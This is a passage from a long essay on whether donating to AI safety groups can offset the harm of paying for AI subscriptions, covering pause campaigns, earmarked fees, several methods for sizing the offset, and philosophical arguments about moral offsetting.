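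Campaigns to pause AI development address the subscriber's harm most directly, because a successful pause delays the danger that a subscription hastens. Dickens favours a global ban on superintelligence until somebody proves it safe, though he calls this "a bad plan" that is merely less bad than the others he has heard. He found good evidence that peaceful nationwide demonstrations help, but none on demonstrations as small as those of PauseAI US, the main group he gave to in 2024. A year later, its protests had produced no big visible effects.

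PauseAI US also organises letters to Congress, which Dickens thinks may be its most valuable work. In May 2025 it campaigned against a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the moratorium. Many state officials had also opposed the moratorium, so the letters may have made no difference. A pause can also leak, as forest protection does, if the activity continues elsewhere. Anthropic's six-week training delay gained an estimated 2 to 3 days, partly because its rivals carried on.

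Experts sometimes disagree about whether a project would help or do harm. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommended 115 grants in its main round, asked a panel of outside organisations for advice on 30 to 35 proposals because people disputed whether the benefits outweighed the harms. While a failed carbon project usually just leaves emissions unchanged, a failed AI safety project could leave the world in more danger, in which case the donor would have added to the harm through both the subscription and the donation.

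For someone who mainly fears acceleration, a small campaigning or lobbying group is probably the best choice. Large funders are less likely to pay for its work, and its success would directly undo the kind of harm the subscription does. But there is little evidence that such groups achieve much. Experienced grantmakers have examined Redwood and FAR.AI closely, but have already given them most of what they need.

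### Before it's too late

A tree planted to offset a flight takes decades to absorb the carbon, and that delay is acceptable to some extent. Donations to AI safety may have much less time to take effect. Coefficient Giving plans for the possibility that AI will transform the world within the next few years, and a student who decides today to become an alignment researcher might need most of that time to train.

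Donations can also be slow to reach AI safety work. Nanda suggested the Long-Term Future Fund to people who didn't work on AI risk. The fund gave out only $1.2 million in 2025 and still had about $3.7 million when it closed in August 2026. It set aside most of this for existing applicants, largely through the first round of Lightcone Commons, which had announced no results by 1 November. The remaining $900,000 or so went to its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which had not published any grants by then either. Money given to the old fund in 2024 as an offset may still not have paid for any work.

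Other parts of the field move faster. Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first discussing it, and the grassroots groups that Gates listed could use money within weeks. A donation also has a little time to take effect, because the harm from a subscription is delayed too. If a payment this year helps justify a data centre that opens in 2028, a donation that takes effect in 2027 can still precede most of the harm.

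### Earmarked subscriptions

Some people would rather direct the subscription payment itself towards safety. One commenter suggested to Watts a checkbox that would reserve a customer's fees for safety research, and thought there was a small but real chance that Anthropic would agree to it.

However, the lab can cut its own safety spending by the amount its customers contribute. Suppose a lab plans to spend $500 million on safety research next year, and customers who tick the box pay it $10 million. The lab can put their $10 million into the safety budget, take out $10 million of its own, and use that to train a bigger model. It could honestly tell those customers that every dollar they paid went to safety research, but it would do only the research it had already planned.

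To prevent this, the lab would have to add the customers' money to whatever it would have spent otherwise. Outsiders can't observe what it would have spent, just as they can't observe how many trees a landowner would have cut down. The lab could promise to exceed last year's budget, but a fast-growing lab would probably have raised its budget anyway. If the earmarked money exceeded the lab's whole safety budget, the cut could not cancel all of it, but the roughly 100 customers Watts expected to care would contribute only $24,000 a year.

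Earmarking the whole fee also leaves nothing to pay for the customer's own use of the model, so the lab would have to cover that with other customers' payments or investors' money. Some people who now refuse to pay might also subscribe because of the checkbox, which would increase the sales the lab shows to investors.

Watts would have paid $15 to $25 a month for the alternative he proposed, a service run by a safety organisation using an open model such as Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama. He admitted he didn't know the profit margins and worried that selling a product might corrupt the organisation over time. Large funders might also reduce their grants to a group that earned money from subscribers.

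Even so, this would do more than the checkbox, because a customer who left ChatGPT for the new service would stop paying OpenAI, so there would be less harm to offset. The safety organisation would receive only what remained of each fee after it paid for computing. But many companies already host open models cheaply, so a ChatGPT subscriber could switch to one of them now and donate the difference in price.

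## How large the donation would have to be

For a subscription that costs $240 a year, people have proposed or implied offsets ranging from a few cents to the full $240. Ladish's figure is a convention, while the others come from calculations that either compare global spending on AI safety with global spending on building AI, or trace the customer's dollar through a lab's valuation and fundraising. They all assume that an extra donation does some good. If large funders cut their own grants by 50 cents for every dollar that small donors give, the calculated figures have to double.

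### A dollar for each dollar

Ladish's convention gives $240 a year. He didn't defend the ratio as a measure of harm, and told a reader that he thought any offset was better than none. The convention is easy to remember, and two people who follow it will give the same amount without having to agree on anything about AI.

However, the price of a subscription is a poor measure of the harm it does. Someone on the free plan would owe nothing, although TheoC argued that free users also help OpenAI. A subscriber who opens ChatGPT twice a month would give as much as one who uses it all day and costs the company money. The convention also ignores how well donations work, so if charities became ten times better at reducing the danger, the donor would still give $240.

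Another reader, peterhartree, told Ladish that such small amounts might not deserve such careful thought. If Ladish's time was worth $500 an hour, half an hour spent on the question cost more than a year of ChatGPT Plus. The commenter david_reinstein replied that Ladish was thinking on behalf of his readers too, and that if his time was so valuable, his insight on questions like this one might be the reason. Both points seem right, and together they make a fair case for a convention, which would let one person do the thinking and save everyone else half an hour.

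### Equal percentages

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum guessed that donating $10 a year would "more than suffice" to offset a $20 monthly subscription, a ratio of 1 to 24. When asked to justify the ratio, the commenter said they hadn't thought about it and didn't plan to, but they suggested a way to calculate the offset. They proposed treating the payment as money the company found on the ground, and assuming that a given percentage increase in safety spending cancels the same percentage increase in capabilities spending (spending on making AI more powerful). The offset is then the payment multiplied by safety spending and divided by capabilities spending.

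Dickens guessed in 2025 that the field spent between $30 million and $100 million a year on safety, and that AI companies would spend $66 billion in 2026. By those figures, a $240 annual subscription raises the companies' spending by about 3.6 parts per billion. Raising safety spending by the same proportion would take a donation of 11 to 36 cents a year, so the commenter's $10 was more than enough.

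The method is exactly right if the danger depends only on the ratio of safety spending to capabilities spending. In that case, doubling both would leave the danger unchanged. Somebody who worries about acceleration shouldn't believe that, because doubling both would probably bring dangerous AI sooner and leave legislators fewer years to react, however well funded the safety researchers were. The method also makes offsets cheapest when almost nobody works on safety. If the entire field ran on $1,000 a year, a few millionths of a dollar would offset a subscription by this method. That could only be true if the first few dollars spent on safety did an enormous amount of good.

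The commenter did not think the size of the donation needed depended much on how likely a catastrophe is. This is mostly right because, as Nanda told TheoC, the harm from the subscription and the good from the donation both grow with the danger. But it does matter why someone expects a catastrophe. A person who thinks alignment is close to impossible should expect a donation to alignment research to do very little good, while the subscription still hastens the disaster.

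Both of Dickens's totals are now far too low. Outside funders expect to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026. Anthropic spent $17.5 billion in the third quarter, and OpenAI had a quarterly operating loss of $13.5 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). OpenAI's quarterly revenue was probably no more than about $11 billion, since Anthropic was outselling it by over 50% by August. The two labs together therefore spend roughly $170 billion a year. Dickens assumed that his three labs made up half of the industry. If the same is true of these two, the industry spends about $340 billion a year, and the offset for a $240 subscription is about $1.30.

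That figure is still rough. The $340 billion includes the cost of answering customers' questions, and the $1.85 billion leaves out the labs' own safety research. Counting that research would raise the offset, but it would also expose another problem with the method. If a lab spent the same share of each new dollar on safety as the industry does overall, a subscription wouldn't change the ratio and would need no offset. Dickens had a related idea in his first draft, that paying a lab might do good if the lab spent some of the money on alignment. He dropped it because the payment also speeds up AI, and because he saw no strong reason to think more revenue would increase total alignment spending.

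Ladish's dollar-for-dollar ratio is correct on the 2026 figures only if a 1% rise in capabilities spending does about 180 times as much harm as a 1% rise in safety spending does good. TheoC, who thought that alignment couldn't make much use of extra money, might accept a factor that large. Most people who give to AI safety presumably don't, because if they did, they would look for a better use of their money.

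### Following the dollar through the stock market

Subscribers also help a lab raise money from investors, and Dickens built his model around this effect. He wrote it in Squiggle, a programming language for what *Introducing Squiggle AI* calls Fermi estimates, rough calculations that combine several guesses. The user enters a range for each uncertain number, and the program works out a range for the answer. His formula is:

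donation = payment × valuation gained per dollar of revenue × spending per dollar of valuation ÷ industry spending × cost of offsetting the whole industry

| Input | Dickens's estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation gained per dollar of revenue | From hardly anything to $36, with $7 as the median | A typical startup was worth 7 times its revenue in 2025, and Anthropic 36 times |
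| Extra spending per dollar of valuation | 5 to 20 cents | The share of their valuation that startups tend to raise |
| Industry spending in 2026 | $66 billion | Money raised by Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company |
| Cost of offsetting the whole industry | $300 million to $10 billion a year | 10 to 100 times his estimate of current safety spending |

Suppose a customer pays $1 and the lab's valuation rises by $7. The lab raises a tenth of that from investors, so it has another 70 cents to spend, which is about one part in 94 billion of the industry's budget. If offsetting the whole industry costs $1.7 billion, the customer's share is just under 2 cents. This method doesn't require estimating how much a dollar changes the chance of extinction, because it assigns each customer a proportional share of the total cost.

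The cost of making AI safe is mostly a guess. Dickens called it the hardest number to estimate and said he had "no clue" what it was. He suspected that even a hundred times more money would fall short if it all went to alignment research, but thought it would probably be enough if some went to policy and advocacy, or to projects that get AI companies to spend $10 on safety for each $1 donated. He considered it "clearly false" that enough money can make AI safe, but had to assume it for the calculation.

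The program gave a mean of 87 cents per dollar, or $209 a year for a $240 subscription, and a median of 6 cents, or $14 a year. Dickens took this to mean that a subscription probably does little harm, with a small chance that it does much more. For instance, if 6 cents is enough in nine cases out of ten and the tenth requires $8.16, the mean is 87 cents. Dickens used the mean. If he had used the median, he would have added $14 to his donations instead of $240.

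### Checking the model

The inputs that Dickens describes don't produce these results. With each uncertain input in the middle of its range, as in the example with $7 and $1.7 billion, the answer is about 2 cents per dollar, a third of his median. With every uncertain input at the top of its range, the answer is still only $1.09. A mean of 87 cents would require nearly all the inputs to be near their maximum nearly all the time.

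In Squiggle, "10 to 100" normally means a 90% chance that the true number lies between 10 and 100, so the program sometimes draws a number well above 100. Even so, if the valuation multiple has a median of 7 and a 5% chance of exceeding 36, and the other ranges are as Dickens described them, the mean is less than 5 cents.

Dickens's code probably gives at least one input, most likely the cost of offsetting the industry, a much wider range than his post does. If the results have the usual shape for this kind of model, a mean of 87 cents and a median of 6 cents imply that the 95th percentile is about 2,000 times the 5th. The ranges in the post imply a factor of about 80. The dollar-for-dollar conclusion therefore depends on some extreme possibilities that Dickens neither describes nor defends in the post.

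The $66 billion figure is also slightly low. Dickens counted $13 billion raised by Anthropic, $40 billion by OpenAI and perhaps $10 billion by xAI, for a total of $63 billion. He assumed that this was half of the industry's money and would last 18 months. Those assumptions give $84 billion a year, which would lower every result by about a fifth.

A more serious problem is that he counted only money from investors, although labs also spend what customers pay them. OpenAI's $40 billion, spread over 18 months, is about $27 billion a year, but the company spent $34 billion in 2025, as Stan reported in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026), and its spending has grown a great deal since.

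Dickens's formula also leaves out the customer's own dollar, though it includes the 70 cents that the dollar attracts from investors. If the lab can spend the whole dollar on development, the payment adds $1.70 to its budget, and the offset rises from just under 2 cents to about 4.5 cents. The correction should be smaller for customers whose computing costs the lab most of what they pay.

### The same calculation in 2026

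Anthropic hoped its planned $100 billion share sale would value it at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). That is 22 to 29 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Dickens's multiple of 7 now looks low. But $100 billion is only 5% to 7% of the valuation, near the bottom of his range for the next input. Multiplying the two inputs cancels out the valuation, so Anthropic would raise about $1.47 per dollar of annual revenue.

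OpenAI's fundraising shows how unstable that number is. In February, the company announced $110 billion of new investment in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), more than $8 for each dollar of its 2025 revenue. In November it raised another $11 billion, as Deutscher reported in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026), or roughly 25 cents per dollar of current annual revenue. Investors don't give OpenAI a fixed amount for each dollar of sales, so a model that uses a fixed multiplier describes at best an average over several years.

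If Anthropic's figure of $1.47 is about right and the lab can also use the customer's whole dollar, each dollar of revenue adds $2.47 to its budget. The industry spends about $340 billion. Dickens's approach fails at the remaining step, which is estimating the cost of offsetting the whole industry. The middle of his range was $1.7 billion, and safety funders expect to give more than that this year. Taken literally, his estimate implies that they have already offset the entire AI industry, which nobody who worries about extinction believes.

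The offset for a $240 subscription is about $3 if the cost is still $1.7 billion, and about $16 if the cost has risen in line with the industry's spending. If the cost is still 10 to 100 times whatever the safety field currently spends, its middle value is now $59 billion and the offset is $102, with a range of $32 to $323. This last version is the most faithful to Dickens's method, but it has the odd effect of raising the offset whenever donors give more. It makes more sense for the cost to grow with the labs, because bigger labs give safety researchers more to keep up with, although the $16 figure still rests on his original guess.

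| Method | Offset for $240 a year |
|---|---|
| Ladish's convention | $240 |
| Forum commenter's guess | $10 |
| Equal percentages, Dickens's totals | $0.11 to $0.36 |
| Equal percentages, 2026 totals | $1.30 |
| Dickens's model, mean | $209 |
| Dickens's model, median | $14 |
| Dickens's model, middle of the stated ranges | $4 |
| Dickens's method, 2026 figures, middle values | $3 to $102 |

The equal-percentages calculation is Dickens's formula without the investors and with a much lower estimate of the safety spending needed to offset the whole industry. Under equal percentages, doubling current safety spending would be enough, while Dickens thinks it would take 10 to 100 times as much. Most of the disagreement is over this number.

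People in a 2024 forum thread about cancelling ChatGPT disagreed about whether a donation could offset a subscription, but gave no figures. One thought a donation would probably more than offset a subscription because safety gets so little money compared with capabilities. Another seriously doubted that any available donation did as much good as funding OpenAI did harm, arguing that large funders had already paid for the best safety projects and that the field was shorter of people than of money. A small field can mean that each extra dollar achieves a lot or that the field has trouble using more money, and we can't tell which from its size alone.

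### Why the average cost is the wrong amount

Even a perfect model of this kind would give a donor a range of possible costs for an offset. The average cost, which is roughly what Dickens donated, is not the donation that would balance the harm on average.

Suppose a subscription does one unit of harm, and a donated dollar undoes either 0.1 units or 10 units, with equal odds. A donated dollar then undoes 5.05 units on average, so a donation of about 20 cents is enough to undo the harm in expectation. Averaging the two possible costs of undoing the harm, $10 and 10 cents, gives $5.05, which is about 25 times as much as needed.

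This is because the average cost is raised by the case where donations barely work, while the expected benefit is raised by the case where they work very well. The break-even donation is the expected harm divided by the expected good that a dollar does. The average of harm divided by good is never lower than this if harm and good are independent, and it can be far higher when nobody knows how well donations work. A donor should budget the $5.05 if somebody is going to reveal the true cost before they pay, but nobody is going to do that for AI safety.

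This makes a large difference to Dickens's results, but how large depends on where his uncertainty lies. Uncertainty about how much harm a subscription does raises the break-even donation, because a small chance of great harm raises the expected harm. Uncertainty about what a donation achieves lowers it, because a small chance of doing a great deal of good raises the expected benefit. If the extra spread in his results comes entirely from uncertainty about the harm, the break-even donation for a $240 subscription is roughly $110 a year. If it comes entirely from uncertainty about the cost of offsetting the industry, the figure is roughly $3. Both are consistent with his mean of 87 cents and median of 6 cents.

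The lower figure is a little suspect because it implies that the less an offsetter knows about whether their donation works, the less they need to give, as long as they can imagine it working very well.

### Balance on average or near-certain cover

A donor who gives the 20 cents in the example will undo about two units of harm if donations work well, but only a fiftieth of a unit if they don't. Half of the time, nearly all of the harm remains. To be sure of undoing it, the donor has to give 50 times as much, or $10. That amount is almost certainly either just enough, if donations work poorly, or far more than needed, if they work well.

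Whether to pay for that certainty depends on what the donor wants from an offset. Someone who only wants the world to be no more dangerous on average needs to give only the break-even amount, though giving more may still do good. Others want to be confident that they haven't left anyone worse off. A person who breaks a neighbour's window could toss a coin and pay for two windows or none, which would cover the damage on average, but the neighbour would have a reasonable complaint if the toss left them with nothing.

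The comparison with the window isn't quite fair, since a subscriber adds only a tiny risk and it seems natural to answer a risk with a reduction in risk. Still, averages call for more caution here than with carbon. A carbon buyer can spread the money over many projects, so that those that do better than expected make up for those that fail. Ladish split his donation between two organisations, which gives some of the same protection. But if more money can't buy more safety, nearly all AI safety donations will fail together, leaving too few successes to make up for the failures.

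The required donation rises quickly with the confidence a donor wants. If the possible costs follow a lognormal distribution with Dickens's mean and median, donating 87 cents per dollar of subscription spending would be enough about 88% of the time. On a $240 annual subscription, 95% confidence would require about $650 a year, or $2.70 per dollar, and 99% confidence would require about $3,100 a year.

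A high chance of fully offsetting the harm may be impossible to buy. Suppose there is a 20% chance that donations to AI safety achieve nothing. The donation needed to offset the harm on average rises by only a quarter, because there is still an 80% chance that donations help. But no donation of any size can give a 95% chance of a full offset, and the average cost of a full offset is infinite. The possibility that donations make things worse is a bigger problem, because a larger donation would then do more damage. Offsetting the harm on average is the only one of these targets that an AI safety donor can realistically hope to meet, and someone who finds that inadequate has a reason not to subscribe.

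### Price plus offset

Once a person has settled on a donation amount, they should treat it as part of the subscription's price. One participant in the 2024 thread argued that if a subscription isn't worth its cost plus the cost of the offset, then perhaps its benefits aren't worth the harm. This rule stops people from using an offset to justify a subscription they wouldn't buy at the full price. MathiasKB, replying to Ladish, expected AI tools to pass this test because their benefits would probably exceed the price of the offset.

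A freelance programmer who earns $50 an hour and saves eight hours a year with a $240 subscription gains time worth $400. The subscription costs $256 with a $16 offset and $342 with the $102 offset, so it is worth buying in both cases. It is not worth buying at Dickens's mean, where the total is $449, or at Ladish's ratio, where it is $480. But saving about ten hours a year, less than an hour a month, would justify even the highest total. The offset will seldom change the decision of people who use AI regularly for work, but it might for someone who pays $20 a month for occasional amusement.

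The choice of ratio matters much more to a firm that spends $1 million a year on AI models. Suppose the models save it $1.2 million in staff time. The firm then comes out ahead if it donates less than $200,000, or 20 cents per dollar spent. The donation would be about $5,400 under equal percentages, about $65,000 under the version of Dickens's method in which costs grow with the labs, and $425,000 under the version that gave $102 for a single subscriber. The last figure is more than twice what the firm gains. Paying someone to investigate the ratio properly is also worthwhile at that scale, though not for one subscriber.

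A firm that fails the test may not have to give up AI entirely, because if it pays by usage, it can apply the rule to each task. An individual on a flat fee can only keep the subscription or cancel it. If the donation is 42.5 cents per dollar spent on the model, the firm should keep only the tasks that return at least $1.43 per dollar. Suppose half of the spending goes on tasks that return $1.80 per dollar and half on tasks that return 60 cents, so that the firm saves $1.2 million, as before. It should stop using AI for the second kind whether or not it offsets, because those tasks lose money. The first kind would still leave it with $187,500 a year after a donation of $212,500.

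## What an offset is supposed to cancel: wrongness, blame or bad results

A donation of exactly the right size might still leave the subscription wrong. According to *Carbon Offsetting*, an influential argument for carbon offsets rests on the claims that emitting and then offsetting has the same net result as not emitting, and that the net result is what matters morally. For AI subscriptions, such a donation would support only the first claim.

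People often judge two acts very differently even when the results are the same. The Slate Star Codex post *Axiology, Morality, Law* (2017) compares murder with failing to give money that would have saved a child from parasitic worms. Each ends in one death, but most people would be horrified by a friend who considered murder and only a little upset with one who considered not donating. So a donation might make up for the bad results of a subscription without making subscribing permissible. It might also keep the donor from becoming a worse person overall, even if subscribing was wrong.

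### Jeff's $200

In *Moral Offsetting* (2019), the philosopher Thomas Foerster separates these possibilities. His main example is Jeff, who used to avoid meat because of the harm to animals. Jeff calculates that a $200 donation to animal welfare charities would prevent as much harm as a year of eating meat causes. He would much rather eat meat and donate an extra $200 than do neither, so he now does both every year. Foerster assumes that eating meat would be wrong without the donation.

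The donation offsets the wrongness of eating meat if eating meat alone is wrong but eating meat and donating is permissible. It offsets the blameworthiness if eating meat alone would make Jeff a morally worse person than neither eating meat nor donating, but doing both would not, even if eating meat is still wrong. The same definitions apply to AI. Suppose Nina pays OpenAI $240 a year, which would be wrong on its own, and gives an AI safety group $240 a year more than she otherwise would.

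Foerster adds three conditions, because his definitions would otherwise cover cases that nobody would call offsetting. First, the bad act has to be harmful even when the person also does the good one. Dropping a child off at soccer practice is wrong if the parent never comes back, but if the parent returns later, the child comes to no harm and the second trip has nothing to offset. If Nina's donation removed all the risk her subscription imposed on each person, she would be like the parent who returns. Foerster distinguishes carbon offsets from moral offsetting on these grounds in a blog post, *Carbon offsetting ≠ moral offsetting* (2019). Nina is more like Jeff if some people still end up worse off because she subscribed, as they may if her donation protects somebody else.

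Some people might object to paying OpenAI even if one subscription harms nobody, perhaps because paying makes them complicit. Foerster's definition of offsetting excludes their case, but he mentions a broader one that would require only that the bad act still violate a duty.

The good act must also be possible without the bad one. Foerster imagines that he is blocking the path to five people in danger, and a rescuer can reach them only by stepping on his foot. The rescue makes stepping on his foot permissible, but it isn't an offset, because the rescuer had no other way to save them. Nina can give her $240 without subscribing to anything, so her donation meets the condition. An alignment researcher who couldn't do her job without ChatGPT would be more like the rescuer.

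Finally, the person must do the good act for the sake of offsetting the bad one, so what Dickens gave to AI safety before he thought of offsetting doesn't count.

Foerster lists several restrictions that someone who believes in offsetting might place on which donations qualify. The donation might have to concern the same subject as the bad act, which would rule out malaria nets as an offset for a ChatGPT subscription. It might have to do at least as much good as the bad act does harm, or two or three times as much if harming people is worse than failing to help them. It might also have to go beyond what the donor already owes. If Nina thinks everyone must give 10% of their income to charity, and she gives exactly that, she can't also count $240 of it as an offset.

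### Cancelling and donating anyway

Nina could cancel ChatGPT and still give the $240, which would be better for the world than subscribing and donating. Whether this makes her subscription wrong depends on what morality requires of people who could do better.

Maximising consequentialism requires people to bring about the best results they can. Its possibilist version permits an act only if it belongs to the best set of acts the person could perform. Nina's best set includes donating but not subscribing, so subscribing is wrong however much she gives.

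The actualist version considers what the person would actually do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains how this differs from possibilism with the example of Professor Procrastinate, whom a student asks for comments on a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and reads it, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. But if she agreed, she would never read the paper, and the student would get no offer. Possibilists think she should agree because she could read the paper, while actualists think she should decline because she wouldn't.

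For an actualist, it doesn't matter that Nina could donate without subscribing if she would in fact spend the money on a holiday when she didn't subscribe. Her subscription is then permissible as long as the donation does at least as much good as the subscription does harm. To check whether her donation depends on the subscription, she can ask herself whether she would keep donating if OpenAI closed her account. If she would, the donation doesn't excuse the subscription.

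This implies that if Nina's neighbour pays for ChatGPT and gives $240 to AI safety, but would have given the money anyway, his subscription is wrong and hers is permissible, only because he is more generous. Some philosophers reject actualism because of awkward consequences like this one.

According to satisficing consequentialism, people only have to do enough good, so Nina doesn't act wrongly merely because she could do better. On local versions, an act is permissible if it does enough good by itself, so her donation can't make her subscription permissible. On a global version, everything a person does is permissible if the total good they do in their life is high enough. A donation could then make a subscription permissible, but only for someone so close to the threshold that paying OpenAI $240 would push them below it. Ladish, who worked on reducing AI risk, would probably be above the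 threshold without his $480.

Rule consequentialists ask which rules would have the best results. If everyone obeyed, a rule requiring people to cancel and donate would do more good than one allowing them to subscribe and donate, so offsetting would be wrong. But people don't always obey the rules they accept, so an easier rule may do more good in practice. Suppose a subscription does one unit of harm, a $240 donation does two units of good, and 1,000 subscribers accept a rule. If the rule requires them to cancel and donate, perhaps 100 obey and the rest keep paying and give nothing, for 200 units of good and 900 of harm. If it allows them to subscribe as long as they donate, perhaps 600 obey and all 1,000 still subscribe, for 1,200 units of good and 1,000 of harm.

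Foerster thinks this could make offsetting permissible but doesn't show that it is. Common-sense morality is also easy enough for most people to follow, and it arguably doesn't allow offsetting. So few people offset their subscriptions that we have little reason to expect 600 out of 1,000 to obey even the easier rule.

Kant held that people must always treat others as ends, never merely as means. Whether someone does so in one act doesn't depend on their other acts. If Nina fails to treat people as ends when she risks their lives for her own convenience, donating can't change that.

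Kant did think that people need to help others only some of the time. Foerster imagines someone who has to help either Gail or Ben but not both, so failing to help Ben is wrong only if they don't help Gail either. If Nina considers a boycott of OpenAI just one way of helping to make AI safe, she could use this reasoning to justify donating instead. But people who offset usually believe that paying a lab endangers others, which is worse than failing to help.

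Nina might reply that she was free to neither subscribe nor donate, so doing both can't be wrong if it leaves the world at least as well off. A 2018 talk at the University of Oxford's *Moral Philosophy Seminar* gave a counterexample. A person can do nothing, sacrifice an arm to save one child, or sacrifice an arm to save five. Many people believe it is permissible to do nothing, but saving only one child seems wrong when the same sacrifice would save five. Saving one is still better than saving none, so an act can be wrong even though it is better than a permissible one.

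The comparison isn't exact, because Nina's better option, cancelling and donating, means giving up ChatGPT. Someone who opens it twice a month would hardly miss it and is in much the same position as the person who saves one child instead of five, but a person who depends on it for work has a better excuse for keeping it.

A speaker at the Oxford seminar in 2022 defended a kind of offsetting on the grounds that helping strangers at every opportunity, or never putting them at even a small risk, would demand far too much of anyone. The speaker argued that people's past and future efforts can make it permissible to do some harm. Giving more to charity might then permit more Sunday drives, even if the charity has nothing to do with carbon. By the same reasoning, a gift to a malaria charity might offset a ChatGPT subscription. The speaker thought such offsetting might not work for a duty owed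 to a particular person.

### When the subscription does some good

These verdicts could change if Nina's subscription helps other people. Suppose she is an alignment researcher whose work each year delays dangerous AI by one minute. In the toy example where a $240 subscription hastens the danger by 0.09 seconds, ChatGPT has to improve her work by only 0.15% to make up for the subscription's harm. If it improves her work by 1%, she delays the danger by another 0.6 seconds, more than six times the amount the subscription hastens it. Even a possibilist would then want her to keep the subscription, and she wouldn't need an offset.

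But she may be able to get similar help without paying a frontier lab. If a free open model would improve her work by 0.9%, the subscription adds only 0.1%, or 0.06 seconds, which is less than the harm it does.

A subscription can also give someone more money to donate. The freelance programmer who spends $240 on a subscription and saves time worth $400 is $160 better off. If a $16 donation offsets the harm, donating the whole $160 would do ten times as much good as the subscription does harm. A possibilist could approve of this subscription but would expect her to give away all $160, unless she could do more good with the money another way. An actualist would find the subscription permissible if she gave $16 and would have given nothing without the subscription.

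### A clean record or a safer world

Foerster thinks a good act can offset the blame for a bad one even if the bad act stays wrong, since bad acts make people morally worse and good acts make them better. But he sees a problem with the offsetter's motive. On a view he takes from the philosopher Julia Markovits, people deserve praise for an act to the extent that their reasons for doing it match the reasons that justify it. A donation to AI safety is justified because it protects people. If Nina donates only to keep her own moral record clean, then on this view she earns no praise to offset the blame for subscribing.

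Foerster calls this an inward-looking motive. A donor with an outward-looking motive wants to avoid leaving the world worse off, so they presumably care about someone in it and deserve some praise. Many donors have both motives and can still make up for a bad act, but they may have to do considerably more good. Foerster thinks even 5% of the praise due for giving a kidney to a stranger would probably outweigh the blame for eating meat. Giving $240 is much less impressive than giving a kidney, so someone who mainly wants a clean record might have to donate far more than the break-even amount.

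Donors can learn about their motives by imagining that the safety group wasted their money. Someone who cares about the danger would want to try again with another group, while someone who wanted a clean record might feel they had already done their part. Ladish seems to have cared mostly about the danger, since he hoped his example would help people coordinate. The people Nanda suspected of counting minor harms in order to be good would be concerned with their own record.

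Pummer's *Impermissible yet Praiseworthy* (2021) gives further reason to separate wrongness from blame. In one case, a person can save 100 strangers by sacrificing a hand, and can also save another stranger's finger by stubbing a toe. Saving only the 100 is wrong, because saving the finger too would take such a small extra sacrifice, but the person still seems to deserve praise overall. In another case, someone misses an expensive flight to save one stranger but lets a second die to keep their own clothes clean, and deserves more blame than praise. A modest donation is probably a much smaller sacrifice than a hand, though the harm one subscriber does may also be very small.

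Other people may still blame someone who offsets. In nine studies of how people judge someone who does both good and harm, Johnson and Ahn (2019) found that good acts only partly made up for bad ones, and that the size of the acts mattered relatively little. People cared about the order of the acts and whether the person had helped those they harmed. Impressions of the person's character best predicted how much blame they received. Doubling a donation may therefore do little to improve how others judge the donor.

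### Giving where the money does most good

As Ladish conceded, a donor who cares about results has no obvious reason to choose AI safety if another cause would do more good, or to stop after offsetting their own harm. The charity Founders Pledge makes the same point about climate change in *Climate & lifestyle*. It estimates that someone could offset a year's emissions for just $200 and says that many people in wealthy countries could give more. It advises them to ask how they can have the biggest effect on climate change.

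Stefánsson's *Should I offset or should I do more good?* (2022) compares buying carbon offsets with donating to a malaria charity. The average American emits about 1,200 tonnes of greenhouse gas over a lifetime, which the cheapest projects might offset for $6,000. This would save between six months and seven years of life in total, spread across billions of people. For the same money, a malaria charity could save one or two people, usually young children, who would typically each gain more than 57 years of life, at least eight times as much as the offsets would save.

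A donation to AI safety might do much more good than the same donation to a malaria charity, depending on how much it takes to offset a subscription. At Stefánsson's prices, $240 given to a malaria charity saves roughly three to five years of life. The toy estimates of the harm from one subscription ran from about three person-months to 23 person-years. If $16 offsets one subscription, $240 offsets 15 of them and saves between about 4 and 345 years of life, which is at worst about as good as the malaria donation and could be far better. If offsetting one subscription takes the full $240, as Ladish's ratio implies, the donation saves between about three months and 23 years, and malaria may be the better choice. A low offset ratio is therefore a reason to keep giving to AI safety after the offset is complete.

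The philosopher John Broome agrees that carbon offsetting is an inefficient way to do good, but he thinks people should do it anyway because emissions harm others, and people normally may not act unjustly for the sake of a greater good. Stefánsson replies that offsetting doesn't prevent the injustice, because the people it protects are probably not the people the emissions harm. He concludes that the donor should choose the charity that does more good. Maheshwari (2022) disagrees in *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good*. She distinguishes a general duty to avoid harming people from specific duties owed to each individual, and argues that if an offset fulfils even some of the specific duties, people have a stronger reason to offset than to support a more effective charity. Her argument may apply better to AI than to climate, since extinction would threaten everyone.

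Barry and Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?* (2022), also resist Stefánsson's advice. They think that if you can remove a serious risk you impose on others, you can't justify leaving it in place by spending the money to do more good elsewhere. On that view, Nina could more easily defend subscribing and offsetting than subscribing and giving to a malaria charity. But they also point out that people can often enjoy themselves in another way and donate what they save. Nina could switch to a free open model and donate the $240 she now pays OpenAI, and she needs a reason not to.

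Berkey (2022), in *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*, goes further than Stefánsson. In his example, Jennifer relaxes by driving through a wealthy neighbourhood five times in a year, in a car that emits a mildly carcinogenic gas. Her drives raise each resident's risk of cancer by about 0.01%. For $1,000 she could remove the same amount of gas from the neighbourhood, leaving the residents with no extra risk. Berkey thinks she has more reason to clean the air in a poor neighbourhood with 25 times the cancer rate instead, or to give to a malaria charity. The wealthy residents have a claim against her, but they still have unjust advantages. Berkey thinks she plausibly owes them an apology in any case.

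Berkey and Stefánsson both take the driving or the emissions as given. Nina could use their arguments to decide what to do with $240 once she has subscribed, but neither of them claims that giving it to a better charity would make the subscription permissible.

Pummer argued in *Whether and where to give* (2016) that giving to a less effective charity may be wrong even if giving nothing would be permissible. If he is right, and Nina doesn't owe anyone an offset, she could do wrong by donating her $240 to an ineffective safety group, though not by keeping it. Still, if she would otherwise spend the money on a holiday, the world is probably better off if she donates it.

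### Doing the easiest good first

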